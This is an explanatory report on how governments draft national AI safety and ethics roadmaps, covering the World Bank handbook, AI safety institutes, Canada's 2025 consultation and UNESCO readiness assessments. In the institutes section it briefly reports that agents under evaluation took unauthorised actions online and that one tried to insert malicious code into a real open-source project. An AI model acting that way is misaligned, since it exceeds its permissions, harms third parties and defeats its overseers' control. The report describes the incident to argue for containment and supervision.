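# National roadmaps for AI safety and ethics: how countries identify their strengths, gaps and emerging risks

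## What a national AI safety roadmap is and how one is drafted

A national AI safety roadmap is a government's plan for dealing with the risks and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). It ties goals to actions, puts the actions in order, and gives each one an owner and a date. The roadmap is usually part of a broader national AI strategy. Canada announced the first such strategy in 2017, and more than 75 had been published by 2025, according to *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank handbook for policy makers (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025). Most of these strategies put economic growth first and address risk alongside plans for skills, data and computing power.

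A national roadmap need not have "roadmap" in its title. Malaysia published a roadmap for 2021–2025, Brazil a plan, Ireland a strategy and Rwanda a policy. Rwanda's policy has the kind of detail to look for in a roadmap, because an outsider can check it. To build a workforce with AI skills, it lists six activities, from a survey of skills gaps to an apprenticeship scheme. Each activity has a lead institution and is scheduled within fiscal years 2023/24 to 2027/28, and all six share one indicator, the number of professionals trained.

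### Roadmaps, strategies, laws and principles

Bjurman Bergman and Appaya separate strategy, which sets a vision and priorities, from policy, which turns them into specific rules and initiatives. A roadmap lists, in order, the steps that lead from strategy to policy.

Suppose a country worries that diagnostic software misses disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. Its government accepts fairness as a general aim by endorsing a statement of principles, such as the OECD's AI Principles or UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. It makes health a priority sector in its strategy. It gives the health regulator, in a roadmap, the money to develop a test for such software and until the end of 2027 to publish it. A law prohibits hospitals from buying software that fails the test.

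Unlike a law, a roadmap carries no penalty. A regulator that misses a roadmap deadline may face awkward questions from parliament or the press, but often does not. This difference can be hard to see because some countries pass their AI strategy through the legislature, while others use only a ministerial declaration. Even a plan that parliament has approved may not create any duty for companies.

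### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety is work to evaluate, prevent and reduce harm from AI systems. A typical safety problem is a model that can help an attacker break into a bank. In many official texts, AI safety chiefly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. For example, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI in September 2026. AI ethics is work on fairness, rights, transparency and accountability in how people build and use AI. It typically deals with problems such as a welfare office ranking claimants with a biased model.

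Official documents often treat AI safety and ethics together. Representatives of 17 Latin American countries signed the Cartagena Declaration in August 2024, pledging to cooperate on AI that is ethical, safe and inclusive. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya group AI, data and cyber safeguards under one heading, "Responsible AI", and one of their questions for drafters lists safety and security among ethical challenges, next to bias and transparency.

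Combining safety and ethics work has practical advantages. The two share some tools, such as an inventory of the systems in use and a channel for reporting incidents, and a small ministry can rarely staff two programmes. Governments also find a joint text easier to sign, because it covers the concerns of those that worry mostly about discrimination and those that worry mostly about biological weapons.

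The risk is that work on either safety or ethics can be mistaken for work on both. World Bank staff sorted the mission and vision statements of 30 national strategies into sixteen themes, which include responsible and ethical development but not safety. The handbook's open-ended list of eight skills for a drafting team includes legal and ethical advice but not testing or securing models. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya also list the idea that AI will quickly surpass human intelligence and escape control as a common misconception, and reply that current systems are far from that level. That reply has become much less convincing since 2025. A country that followed the handbook exactly could produce a respectable chapter on fairness and privacy without having anyone able to test a frontier model.

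Separating safety from ethics also has drawbacks, as a 2026 debate in Germany shows. The government had decided to create an institute for AI safety. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, describes how the digital industry association Bitkom wanted it to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted it to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing. Bitkom's version would be easier to staff and evaluate, but it would offer little guidance on AI in job applications and clinics, where most Germans will encounter it. A roadmap would probably work better as one document with separate actions for safety and ethics, so that progress on fairness cannot hide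 a missed deadline for model testing.

### The team that writes it

The World Bank handbook does not assume that every country needs a national AI strategy. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya think such strategies work best where a country has some central leadership and some consensus between national and regional bodies. Elsewhere, a government can combine sector rules, voluntary codes, executive orders and international frameworks, or cover AI in its general digital strategy. It can also use individual parts of the drafting process, for example to review its existing policies.

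A government that wants a strategy first has to decide who will lead the work. The job usually goes to the ministry responsible for technology or to one that has worked on AI before. Canada chose its innovation ministry and Japan its economy ministry, while Egypt set up a National Council for Artificial Intelligence. A new central body can coordinate across sectors, but it costs more and needs time to build relationships with the ministries. An explicit mandate from the head of state or government makes it easier for whoever leads to keep other ministries in line.

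The lead body then appoints a task force, a group that gives expert advice within a fixed time. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya describe two main ways to organise one. In an internal team, specialists from inside and outside government work full time within the lead ministry, so they can concentrate on the strategy and see it as a whole. In a hub-and-spoke model, a small central team coordinates experts who stay in their own ministries or universities and contribute part time. This is cheaper and brings in people who know how a hospital or a court works, though they have other jobs to do.

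The handbook also describes international partnership, in which foreign experts or organisations join the team. Many low- and middle-income countries rely on such help from organisations such as UNESCO and the World Bank. But outsiders may lack the access and authority to assign work to government bodies, and the country's own officials learn less when outsiders do more of the work. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya therefore advise governments to keep the lead through internal teams or a hub, and to retain custody of the documents.

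### The seven modules

Governments usually take eight to ten months to develop a strategy. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya divide the work into seven modules, some of which can overlap or repeat.

| Module | Who does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get set up | Government leaders and the lead ministry | A responsible body, a task force and its terms of reference |
| 2. Map the landscape | The task force, with data from the statistics office and other agencies | An overview of existing policies, a stakeholder map and an assessment of the country's AI maturity |
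| 3. Set the direction | The task force, with stakeholders in a workshop | Objectives, a mission statement and a vision statement |
| 4. Define the focus | Sub-teams for each topic, with help from AI practitioners | Priority sectors, a list of AI uses, an analysis of strengths and weaknesses, and the strategy's pillars |
| 5. Shape actions | A sub-committee drawn from the ministries concerned, and the agencies that will carry out the actions | A policy gap analysis and a set of measurable actions |
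| 6. Prepare for implementation | The task force and the future owners of the actions | An implementation plan, a results framework and a communications plan |
| 7. Adopt, launch and adjust | The body that coordinates implementation | The adopted strategy and periodic progress reports |

**The task force sets itself up** at its first meeting by agreeing on its terms of reference, timetable and outputs, and creating a secretariat. Under the handbook's sample terms of reference, the group identifies barriers to AI growth and recommends ways to encourage that growth. A government that wants a safety roadmap has to change that mandate at this stage, because it sets the purpose of the later modules.

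To **map the landscape**, the task force collects the laws and strategies that already affect AI, such as those on data protection, cybersecurity and education. It lists whom to involve, including at least ten local AI practitioners if the country has that many. It also reviews the country's connectivity, computing power, local data, skills, safeguards and support for innovation. One suggested measure is the share of civil servants trained in AI ethics and law.

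Drafters then set objectives, which are supposed to follow from that review and take account of risks such as wider inequality and youth unemployment. Countries set different priorities at this stage. Rwanda's vision is to become a global centre for AI research and innovation, while Ireland's stresses a people-centred, ethical approach.

To define the roadmap's focus, the team ranks sectors by how much they could benefit from AI and how ready they are for it. Healthcare is the most common choice, appearing in 25 of the 30 strategies that World Bank staff compared. The ranking also helps a safety roadmap identify where AI failures will harm the country, because those are the sectors where it is promoting AI. Much of the material comes from interviews. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya suggest 10 to 30 interviews to map how people in the country already use AI, and 10 to 20 for the analysis of strengths,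 weaknesses, opportunities and threats, though a team can combine them. Sri Lanka's analysis listed comprehensive data protection law as a strength, a shortage of advanced AI engineers as a weakness and brain drain as a threat. The team then groups its plans under five to eight pillars and matches each to a specific agency.

**Shape actions.** The strategy starts to become a roadmap when a sub-committee compares each objective with existing policy (the gap analysis) and writes actions to close the difference. Each action should be "SMART": specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and timebound. The handbook gives five examples, including putting AI systems in ten government agencies by 2027 and getting 30 percent of large companies to adopt ethical guidelines within three years. The guidelines example is the only one about ethics, and it measures adoption, which is much easier than changing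 what companies do. None of the five concerns safety testing. A safety-testing action might be for a named laboratory to test every model the government buys for medical use, starting in 2028.

To **prepare for implementation**, drafters name a responsible body, an output, an indicator and a timeline for each action. They are supposed to check that the body has the capacity, money and authority for the task. They also write a results framework, which uses indicators to link actions to outcomes. Malaysia placed its coordination unit under the prime minister's office. In December 2024 it launched a National AI Office, whose tasks include drafting the next plan, for 2026–2030.

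**Adopt, launch and adjust.** Once the task force has finished, it dissolves and a ministry or AI office takes over. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya recommend reviewing the roadmap regularly and revising it every three to five years. They note that strategies written before the generative AI breakthroughs of late 2022 may already need review. Even three years is a long time in AI safety work. The first AI safety institute opened in November 2023, and eleven countries had one by late 2026.

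### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI models, studies their risks and advises government. Some countries use "security" in the name. Many roadmap actions on frontier models need to be assigned to such a body, because an ordinary ministry lacks both the staff and the access to test the models.

The British institute became the model for others. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* traces it to a government taskforce of April 2023, which gained momentum when OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic promised access to their models before release. Now called the AI Security Institute, it is a directorate of the UK's science ministry. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill. It also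 cannot necessarily make a company delay a release or strengthen its safeguards. Wählisch warns that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose the access it needs for the next test.

Testing also brings dangers. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at the British institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Staff had given the agents internet access and were not actively monitoring them. A roadmap that creates an institute should therefore include the cost of containment and supervision.

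Governments agreed on a loose description of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) quotes the wording, which says an institute may do safety research, testing "and/or" guidance, so a body that only writes guidance qualifies. The US commerce secretary launched an international network of these institutes at the same summit, and its members first met that November in San Francisco, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The membership has not changed since. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

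India and Germany also have institutes but do not appear on that list. Germany's National Security Council decided to create one on 8 June 2026, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. The German institute began as a virtual body with staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator. It has no regulatory powers, and Pralle and colleagues describe its permanent legal form, location and exact mandate as open. Adding India and Germany brings the total to eleven countries and the European Union. This may be slightly low, since All Tech Is Human also mentions institutes emerging in Brazil and Israel.

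The word "safety" has gone out of favour. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness. That December the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Drafters who assign a task to an institute would do well to describe it in full, because the next government may change the institute's name and mission.

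### The evidence behind a roadmap

Bjurman Bergman and Appaya find that countries draw on four main sources when deciding what to include in their national strategies. In their examples, Nigeria relied on stakeholders, Egypt on expert advice, India on a stocktake of useful applications, and South Korea on alignment with international norms.

For safety and ethics the evidence is more varied, and each kind suits a particular question. Public consultations, which are open calls for views, can show what respondents want and fear. Expert task forces can advise on what is technically sound. A readiness assessment, which is a questionnaire or an index, covers the laws, skills and institutions a country already has. Comparing the country's policy documents with a benchmark or with another country's can help identify what is missing. Measures of comparative advantage can help show which safety work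 the country could do while giving up the least of its other activities. Policy experts use cases and a country's position in the world to argue where it should specialise. This question is of special interest to middle powers, which have real economic or diplomatic weight but do not lead AI development. Foresight methods such as horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new risks, can help identify risks that current policy does not cover.

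## Consultations and task forces: what governments learn by asking

Most governments begin collecting evidence for a roadmap by holding a public consultation or by questioning experts they have chosen. Canada did both in October 2025, when it started work on a new AI strategy. It then published enough of the material for outsiders to check its conclusions against what people had written.

### Canada's 30-day sprint

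Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, announced a "national sprint" on 26 September 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The consultation ran from 1 to 31 October, and anyone could fill in an online survey or email comments. Solomon also appointed a task force of 28 people. Each member was to consult their own network and report on one of eight themes.

The survey had 26 open-ended questions under the same eight themes. Fourteen were about research, companies and computing infrastructure, including one that asked what support Canada's AI champions would need to "own the podium". Three were about safe AI and public trust, including one on the standards and regulations that would make AI products trustworthy. Another three were about security, including threats to critical infrastructure and the use of AI in defence. The rest were about adoption and education. No question asked whether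 Canada should rule out AI for some uses.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry in charge, released its findings in February 2026. Its official summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), records over 11,300 participants and 64,600 answers, so the average participant answered fewer than six of the 26 questions. The task force delivered 32 reports, because some members wrote more than one. Nearly 300 other papers and letters did not follow the questionnaire.

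These counts match those on the ministry's web page, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, which rounds the number of participants to "more than 11,000 Canadians", though around 2 percent of those who gave a location were outside Canada. The official list of task force members, ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*, has 28 names, although some press reports give the number as 26.

### How language models sorted the answers

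ISED ran the answers through SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. It also built its own system from four large language models, one each from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned up the text and assigned the answers to themes and subthemes. Officials reviewed the results at several stages and reported that the system categorised at least 90 percent of responses correctly. ISED put the task force reports through the same process and used the models' text in its summary, sometimes word for word. It estimated that this saved months.

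A 90 percent success rate could still leave about 6,500 answers in the wrong category. These errors would hardly affect a theme with 10,000 answers, but if only 50 people raised an unusual risk, the models could easily put most of their answers under a more familiar theme. People writing a safety roadmap need to know about unusual risks. ISED consulted outside researchers, who suggested a way to search for minority opinions. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that ISED did not publish its prompts or explain how it measured success.

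The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost also objected that respondents could not opt out of having language models process their answers, and that three of the four models came from American companies, which is awkward for a strategy that promotes digital sovereignty. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost accepted that automation has a role when thousands of people respond, provided that others can verify the analysis. ISED could have made that possible by publishing a sample of hand-sorted answers and the models' error rate for each theme.

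ISED did publish the raw answers and all the task force reports. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa credited the ministry for this, noting that nobody had to file an access-to-information request and that the openness made the criticism possible.

### What the summary reported about safety and ethics

According to the summary, respondents wanted independent audits, clear disclosure of AI use, oversight bodies and certification standards that depend on a system's risk. They worried about bias, privacy, lost jobs and the environmental footprint of AI infrastructure. Many were sceptical of generative AI and demanded strict regulation with penalties. Under other themes, they proposed AI assurance labs, exercises in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and strict liability laws, which make a company pay for harm even if nobody proves negligence.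 Task force members also suggested public dashboards, trust labels and tiered risk assessments.

Nearly all of this concerns AI ethics or cybersecurity. The summary's two passages on safe AI don't mention frontier models or Canada's AI safety institute. Perhaps few people wrote about these topics, but the survey also had no questions about them, and the models may have grouped such answers under a broader theme.

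The summary also gives no numbers for these views. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords in the raw data. Words about AI's economic benefits appeared in 35.6 percent of entries and words about its harms in 34.6 percent. Ethical harms came up in 32 percent, environmental harms in 27 percent and productivity in only 21 percent.

These figures are rough, because a keyword count cannot distinguish someone who hopes for efficiency from someone who is tired of hearing about it, and some respondents may have picked up words such as "ethically" from the questions. Still, harm was clearly not a fringe concern. When BetaKit asked how the ministry had weighted the responses, the minister's office did not answer and referred it to the summary and the data file. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who had taken part in an earlier federal consultation, was not surprised by the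 lack of detail, since such exercises are meant to "get a pulse" of the country's priorities. That is a reasonable defence, but it means drafters cannot use the summary to decide how to divide money between safety and growth.

*An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) identifies a more serious problem in the summary's account of the task force. Michael Geist, a law professor, ran all 32 task force reports through two commercial AI tools and compared the results with the government's summary. The experts agreed that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, but they disagreed about regulation. Some wanted to move quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment, put Canadian firms at a disadvantage and cover technologies that Canada does not control. The summary presented trust as a shared goal and left out most of the disagreement.

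This comparison would be weak evidence on its own, because Geist relied on the same kind of tool as the ministry. But a human reporter read all 348 pages for BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* and also found that proposals varied widely and sometimes conflicted. Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to the ministry, looked through some of the reports and wrote that the "diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not". Drafters mainly need the prescriptions, because each action in a roadmap commits the country to one.

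Scassa noticed that the summary similarly softens the public's answers. Its body contains repeated calls for meaningful regulation, but its conclusion emphasises certification, audits and AI literacy, which amount to self-regulation unless they are backed by law. The conclusion does keep one legal demand, strict liability laws, which it lists under security.

### Who answered, and who did not

Even a perfect summary would not have shown what Canadians as a whole think, because people choose whether to respond, and those with strong views or a direct interest are more likely to do so.

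In a hypothetical country of one million adults, 5 percent work in jobs that AI threatens. If 1.9 percent of these 50,000 workers respond to an open government consultation, and 0.1 percent of the other 950,000 adults do, each group submits 950 responses. The threatened workers make up half of the responses but only 5 percent of adults, because they were 19 times as likely to take part.

Now suppose that 90 percent of the threatened workers want to ban a certain use of AI, as do 30 percent of everyone else. Support for the ban is 33 percent among the public:

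0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 30% = 33%

Among the responses it is 60 percent:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

A minority view now looks like a majority. If the two groups kept responding at their current rates, collecting ten times as many responses would still give a result of 60 percent. A random sample of 1,000 adults would usually come within three percentage points of the true figure. ISED called its exercise the largest public consultation in its history, but a larger consultation does not correct for self-selection.

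The Canadian data are too incomplete to correct for an unrepresentative sample. ISED's web page puts the technology sector first, at 35 percent, but that share covers only the 1,860 people who answered a question about their organisation's sector, and they could evidently choose more than one. Only 3,146 respondents gave their age, and 5 percent of those were 65 or older. Of the 3,132 who gave a location, 7.6 percent were in Quebec, home to more than a fifth of Canadians. Statisticians can give more weight to underrepresented groups only if they know who belongs to them. Even then, weighting by age or province cannot correct for the fact that, within each group, the people who care most are the most likely to respond.

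In October 2025 about 40 organisations and many academics announced a boycott of the consultation in an open letter, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*. The signatories, who included Amnesty International and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, objected to the deadline, to what they considered leading questions and to the absence of human rights groups from the task force. They refused to take part until the government extended the consultation to 2 February 2026, rewrote the survey and appointed a more representative task force. The boycott publicised their objections, but it also kept the views of many of the best-informed critics out of the data that officials later analysed with the help of language models.

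The government did not extend the public deadline. Scassa argues that short deadlines favour those with time and resources over small businesses, civil society groups and people with full workloads. Solomon had wanted to present the strategy by the end of 2025, but it came out in June 2026. The delay would have left time for the three extra months that the signatories requested.

Civil society groups boycotted ISED's consultation and set up their own, the People's Consultation on AI. It opened in January 2026 (ICLMG, *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI*) and took submissions until mid-March. The organisers then sent the submissions to the government. Respondents chose whether to take part, as they did in ISED's consultation, so the results are no more representative. But the People's Consultation gave officials arguments that the boycott had kept out of the official record.

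Respondents with a stake in the outcome can still provide useful information. In their submission, *Canada's AI Strategy Task Force*, the federal research funders NSERC, SSHRC, CIHR and CFI predictably called for more support for AI research. They also warned that much of the country's health data infrastructure depends on temporary grants, and that important datasets could deteriorate when the grants expire. A government can learn of such a problem from a single respondent, even an unrepresentative one.

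Canada's response was large by international standards. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied three earlier calls for comment on AI. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, the United States 326 on AI models that anyone can download, and Colombia 73 on its roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI. Individuals sent about three quarters of the American comments and just over a third of the published Australian ones. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 respondents were academics, and only three came from civil society organisations. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments did enough to publicise its call or to show what it did with the answers.

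### The task force and the National Council

With an appointed task force, the concern is whom the government selects rather than who chooses to take part. On the official list, at least 11 of the 28 members worked for companies or investment firms. One came from a union, and one led a First Nations technology organisation. The group on safe AI and public trust consisted of an engineering dean, the chief AI officer of Cohere, the head of a media and democracy research centre, and a student of law and business. The security group included the head of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety.

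Black scholars protested that the original task force had no Black member, although bias is among the best-known risks of AI. According to Scassa, the government then hurriedly added a Black law student.

The task force's membership probably influenced its advice. The Logic reported that members asked for bigger tax breaks for founders and more public purchasing from Canadian suppliers. These may be good ideas, but founders and suppliers would benefit from them directly. A task force can also be far more precise than the public, and a precise proposal lets drafters know which ministry to contact. Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* proposed handling most of the safety recommendations through two existing frameworks, an online harms act that would cover AI platforms and an amended privacy act.

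The dispute over seats resumed a year later, when Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026 to advise on how the strategy should develop. The council has 13 members, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (Nichols, 2026, *Federal government launches new national AI council*). Two members, Ajay Agrawal and Patrick Pichette, had served in the task force's group on growing Canadian companies.

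Later that month the civil society campaign AI by All published an open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. The campaign had sorted the council's members by background and found researchers, investors, executives and AI safety experts, but nobody clearly there to represent civil society or community groups. It asked for permanent seats for these groups, labour, disability organisations and young people. It also wanted a separate process for Indigenous peoples, designed with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments. A similar coalition had already proposed a parallel council in 2025, according to Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*.

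A council of 13 has too few seats for every group on that list, and one disability advocate cannot speak for all disabled Canadians. The campaign's better argument is about what these groups know. A welfare rights group, for example, will often learn that an automated system is rejecting valid claims long before an investor does. Control of the agenda may matter as much as membership. *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Carney will be actively involved in setting it, so he will influence what the council considers even if its advice is independent.

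### Workshops and citizens' panels

Governments also hold stakeholder workshops, where officials discuss proposals with invited organisations that have a known interest. Australia held 11 roundtables for 204 people and an online town hall for 345 alongside its 2023 call for submissions. Workshops allow follow-up questions. If a hospital explains why a testing rule would not work, for example, the regulator can suggest another on the spot. However, outsiders usually learn little about these workshops. Aaronson and Moreno could not find out who had attended the Australian events because the government released no details about participants.

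The organisers of a citizens' panel typically invite thousands of people at random, then draw a group from those who accept, so that it resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts, question them and write recommendations together. Belgium held such a panel on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. About 60 members met over three weekends.

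In a panel of 60, the threatened workers from the earlier example would have about three seats rather than half of them. Some self-selection remains, since most people decline the invitation. Sixty people are also too few for a poll, because even with a random draw the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. A panel is valuable because it can show what ordinary people conclude, and why, once they have had time to learn about a subject. The choice of experts who brief them is therefore very important.

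| Method | Who is heard | What drafters can infer | What they cannot infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Anyone who knows about it and has the time and motivation | Which concerns, facts and arguments exist | How many people share them |
| Appointed task force | Experts the government chose | Which options are workable, and where experts disagree | What the public or the wider profession thinks |
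| Stakeholder workshop | Invited organisations | Which objections and compromises to expect | What groups without an organisation need |
| Citizens' panel | A small, randomly drawn group | What people from all walks of life recommend after learning about the issue | Precise levels of public support |

These methods work best in combination. An open call can produce a long list of risks, a citizens' panel can consider which of them matter most, and a task force can turn the result into actions. If a government only needs to know how common a view is, it should commission a poll. In an Abacus Data poll cited by BetaKit, 61 percent of Canadians saw AI as a threat and 52 percent did not trust the federal government to oversee it.

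### Simulated adults are not a consultation

Online surveys are particularly bad at reaching people who do not use computers. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) tried to anticipate these people's reactions by simulating them. They took 3,200 records from the Canadian part of an OECD survey of adult skills, which covers people aged 16 to 65, and turned each record into a short description of a person, with details such as education, job, health and use of digital technology. They then had a language model, GPT-5-mini, play each person and rate 20 policies from Canada's new strategy on a six-point scale.

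Each simulated adult rated how much they supported each policy, how likely it was to benefit them directly, and how well it would improve AI literacy among Canadian adults. The table shows the percentage of ratings in the upper half of the scale.

| Digital technology use at home | Support | Benefits me | Improves AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 99.8 | 63.4 | 39.1 |
| Average | 99.7 | 57.7 | 37.5 |
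| Low | 99.4 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| None, ever | 90.4 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| All simulated adults | 99.5 | 56.4 | 35.9 |

Support was nearly unanimous, but many of the simulated adults did not expect to benefit, especially those with little digital experience. The exception was free introductory AI education, which got a high benefit rating 94.8 percent of the time from those with lower digital use and 82.9 percent of the time from those with higher use. The low literacy scores are less informative than they seem, because the question did not suit many of the policies. For example, a privacy reform that was not proposed as a way to teach people about AI got a high benefit rating 98.5 percent of the time and a high literacy rating 10.7 percent of the time.

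The researchers also staged 1,533 conversations between simulated adults who had rated the same policy very differently. In 91.6 percent of the conversations, the second speaker began by explicitly agreeing with the first. They still produced practical suggestions, such as paid time off for training, device loans, and paper forms for patients who do not want to share their health data.

Das and colleagues state, with good reason, that the ratings are not estimates of public opinion. Real Canadians were divided about AI both in the consultation and in the Abacus poll, so the 99.5 percent support reflects the language model's tendency to agree more than it reflects Canadian opinion. The digital divide in the results may also be partly artificial, because the descriptions told the model how much technology each person used and the model may have relied on a stereotype. Only 48 of the 3,200 simulated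 adults had never used a device. The study did not compare any of the ratings with those of real people.

Other simulations have done better. Das and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents based on interviews with 1,052 people reproduced those people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But each agent had a whole interview to draw on, and the researchers could check its answers against the person's own.

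Simulating the public is more useful for preparing a consultation than for replacing one, even if the simulation is accurate. A simulated nurse cannot report that a hospital's new software failed last week. Simulated citizens cannot complain that the government ignored them, or decide to trust a policy because they had a say in it. But if simulated adults without devices keep asking for paper forms, officials can go to a library or community centre and ask real adults without devices whether they want paper forms.

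### A roadmap from outside government

In the Philippines, the data company CirroLytix and the civil society group Data and AI Ethics PH drew up an AI roadmap without a government request, with support from the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation. They discussed it on 2 February 2026 at a forum with members of Congress, education and planning officials, the Commission on Human Rights and industry associations. The organisers' account, published in Manila Bulletin as *A roadmap to transform the country* (2026), says the Philippines has high AI usage but low readiness. It reports that 86 percent of the country's knowledge workers use AI, but that promising research projects end up in "pilot graveyards".

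The roadmap has four parts: education, engineering, enforcement and ethics. On enforcement, participants opposed a single large AI law and preferred executive orders, national standards and codes of ethics for each sector. On ethics, they wanted ways for citizens to seek redress when AI harms them. The roadmap is most concrete on education, where the organisers say three government agencies are already carrying out its recommendations as part of a national training programme.

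Because the roadmap began outside government, its organisers could choose their own questions and bring agencies together without waiting for a mandate. Bella Vanessa Suansing, a legislator at the forum, praised it as the country's "first codified, comprehensive blueprint" for AI. But the organisers cannot assign work or budgets to ministries, so they planned to submit the roadmap to Congress and the agencies preparing the national strategy.

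The underlying report is titled *Grassroots Perspectives*, but the forum's participants were mostly officials, companies, universities and established civil society groups. The meeting that reached a consensus against a large AI law included the industry that such a law would regulate. One of the industry associations, the Analytics & AI Association of the Philippines, also offered its members as testbeds for new rules. This could help a regulator with few technical staff, as long as the companies do not judge their own results.

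## Readiness assessments and indexes

Consultations can show what people want from AI policy, but drafters also need to know which laws, skills and institutions their country already has. To find out, they can fill in a detailed questionnaire about the country or look up its scores in an index, in which researchers score many countries on the same indicators. Both tools are much better at identifying these laws, skills and institutions than at showing whether they work.

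### UNESCO's questionnaire

In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation acknowledges in paragraph 49 that countries are not equally ready to carry it out, and commits UNESCO to developing a method for assessing each country's readiness. UNESCO launched this method, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, in December 2022.

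The questionnaire in UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) combines written answers with statistics in five dimensions.

| Dimension | Example of a question | Example of a statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Does the AI strategy include a budget for its measures? | Score on a cybersecurity index |
| Social and cultural | Is there online content to train AI in every official language? | Gender gap in internet use |
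| Scientific and educational | Are there AI ethics courses for the general public? | AI ethics publications per person |
| Economic | Is there a strategy for AI's impact on jobs? | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills |
| Technical and infrastructural | Does the country help to set AI standards? | Distance to the nearest data centre |

Many of the statistics come from public databases, so UNESCO can fill them in beforehand. The written answers take more work. For most laws and policies, the country's team gives the name and a link, says whether anyone has assessed how well the policy works, and answers follow-up questions. The national AI strategy alone has ten follow-up questions, including whether it has a detailed implementation plan, a budget and a body in charge, which help distinguish a roadmap from a vision.

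UNESCO seeks the support of senior politicians so that ministries will share their data. At the same time, it sets up a national team with members from ministries, universities, civil society and companies. A local consultant usually coordinates the team and writes up its answers. UNESCO trains the team at a launch event, where the members also agree on a work plan. Halfway through, they can hold a workshop to discuss what is missing and how to get it. At a final workshop, they present a draft to a wider group for feedback. UNESCO then publishes the country report, which includes a roadmap of recommendations. A country can repeat the exercise to track its progress.

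The number of participating countries grew from about 50, soon after Chile became the first to finish, to over 60 in May 2025 and over 70 in November 2025, when UNESCO (2025) described the work to a UN commission on science and technology. These figures include countries that were still working on their assessments.

### What the country reports found

Chile completed its readiness assessment in less than a year. *RAM Methodology*, an article on the website of the Latin American AI Index, describes how a commission of several ministries filled in the questionnaire while 300 people attended workshops in six regions. The assessors found that ministries coordinated poorly on data, which made it hard for agencies to share information quickly and securely, and that Chile had no policy on AI and the environment. The report recommended prioritising data protection and cybersecurity laws, writing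 AI strategies for municipalities, studying AI's effects on culture and the environment, investing in infrastructure, and retraining workers. It also proposed a specialised body to oversee AI policy. Most of these recommendations are specific enough to assign to a ministry.

UNESCO reported findings from four other countries and drew a lesson from each.

| Country | Finding | UNESCO's lesson |
|---|---|---|
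| Kenya | Internet connectivity is 17 percent in rural areas and 44 percent in urban ones; most of the nine data centres are in Nairobi | Give rural researchers secure, affordable infrastructure |
| South Africa | 15 percent of people have basic digital skills (about 44 percent worldwide) and 5 percent have advanced ones (7.5 percent worldwide) | Expand national education and AI training |
| Senegal | Farming tools trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas failed elsewhere; women make up under 30 percent of science and technology students | Build datasets that cover all regions, languages and groups |
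| Indonesia | Research spending is 0.2 percent of GDP; the country needs 9 million more technology workers by 2030 | Fund researchers who understand AI |

UNESCO chose these examples for a report on science and innovation, so they lean towards skills and infrastructure. But the Senegalese finding concerns safety as well as research, because a farmer who follows bad advice from an AI tool can lose a harvest. It is also the only one of the four findings that someone drafting a roadmap could not have found in ordinary statistics on education, spending and internet access.

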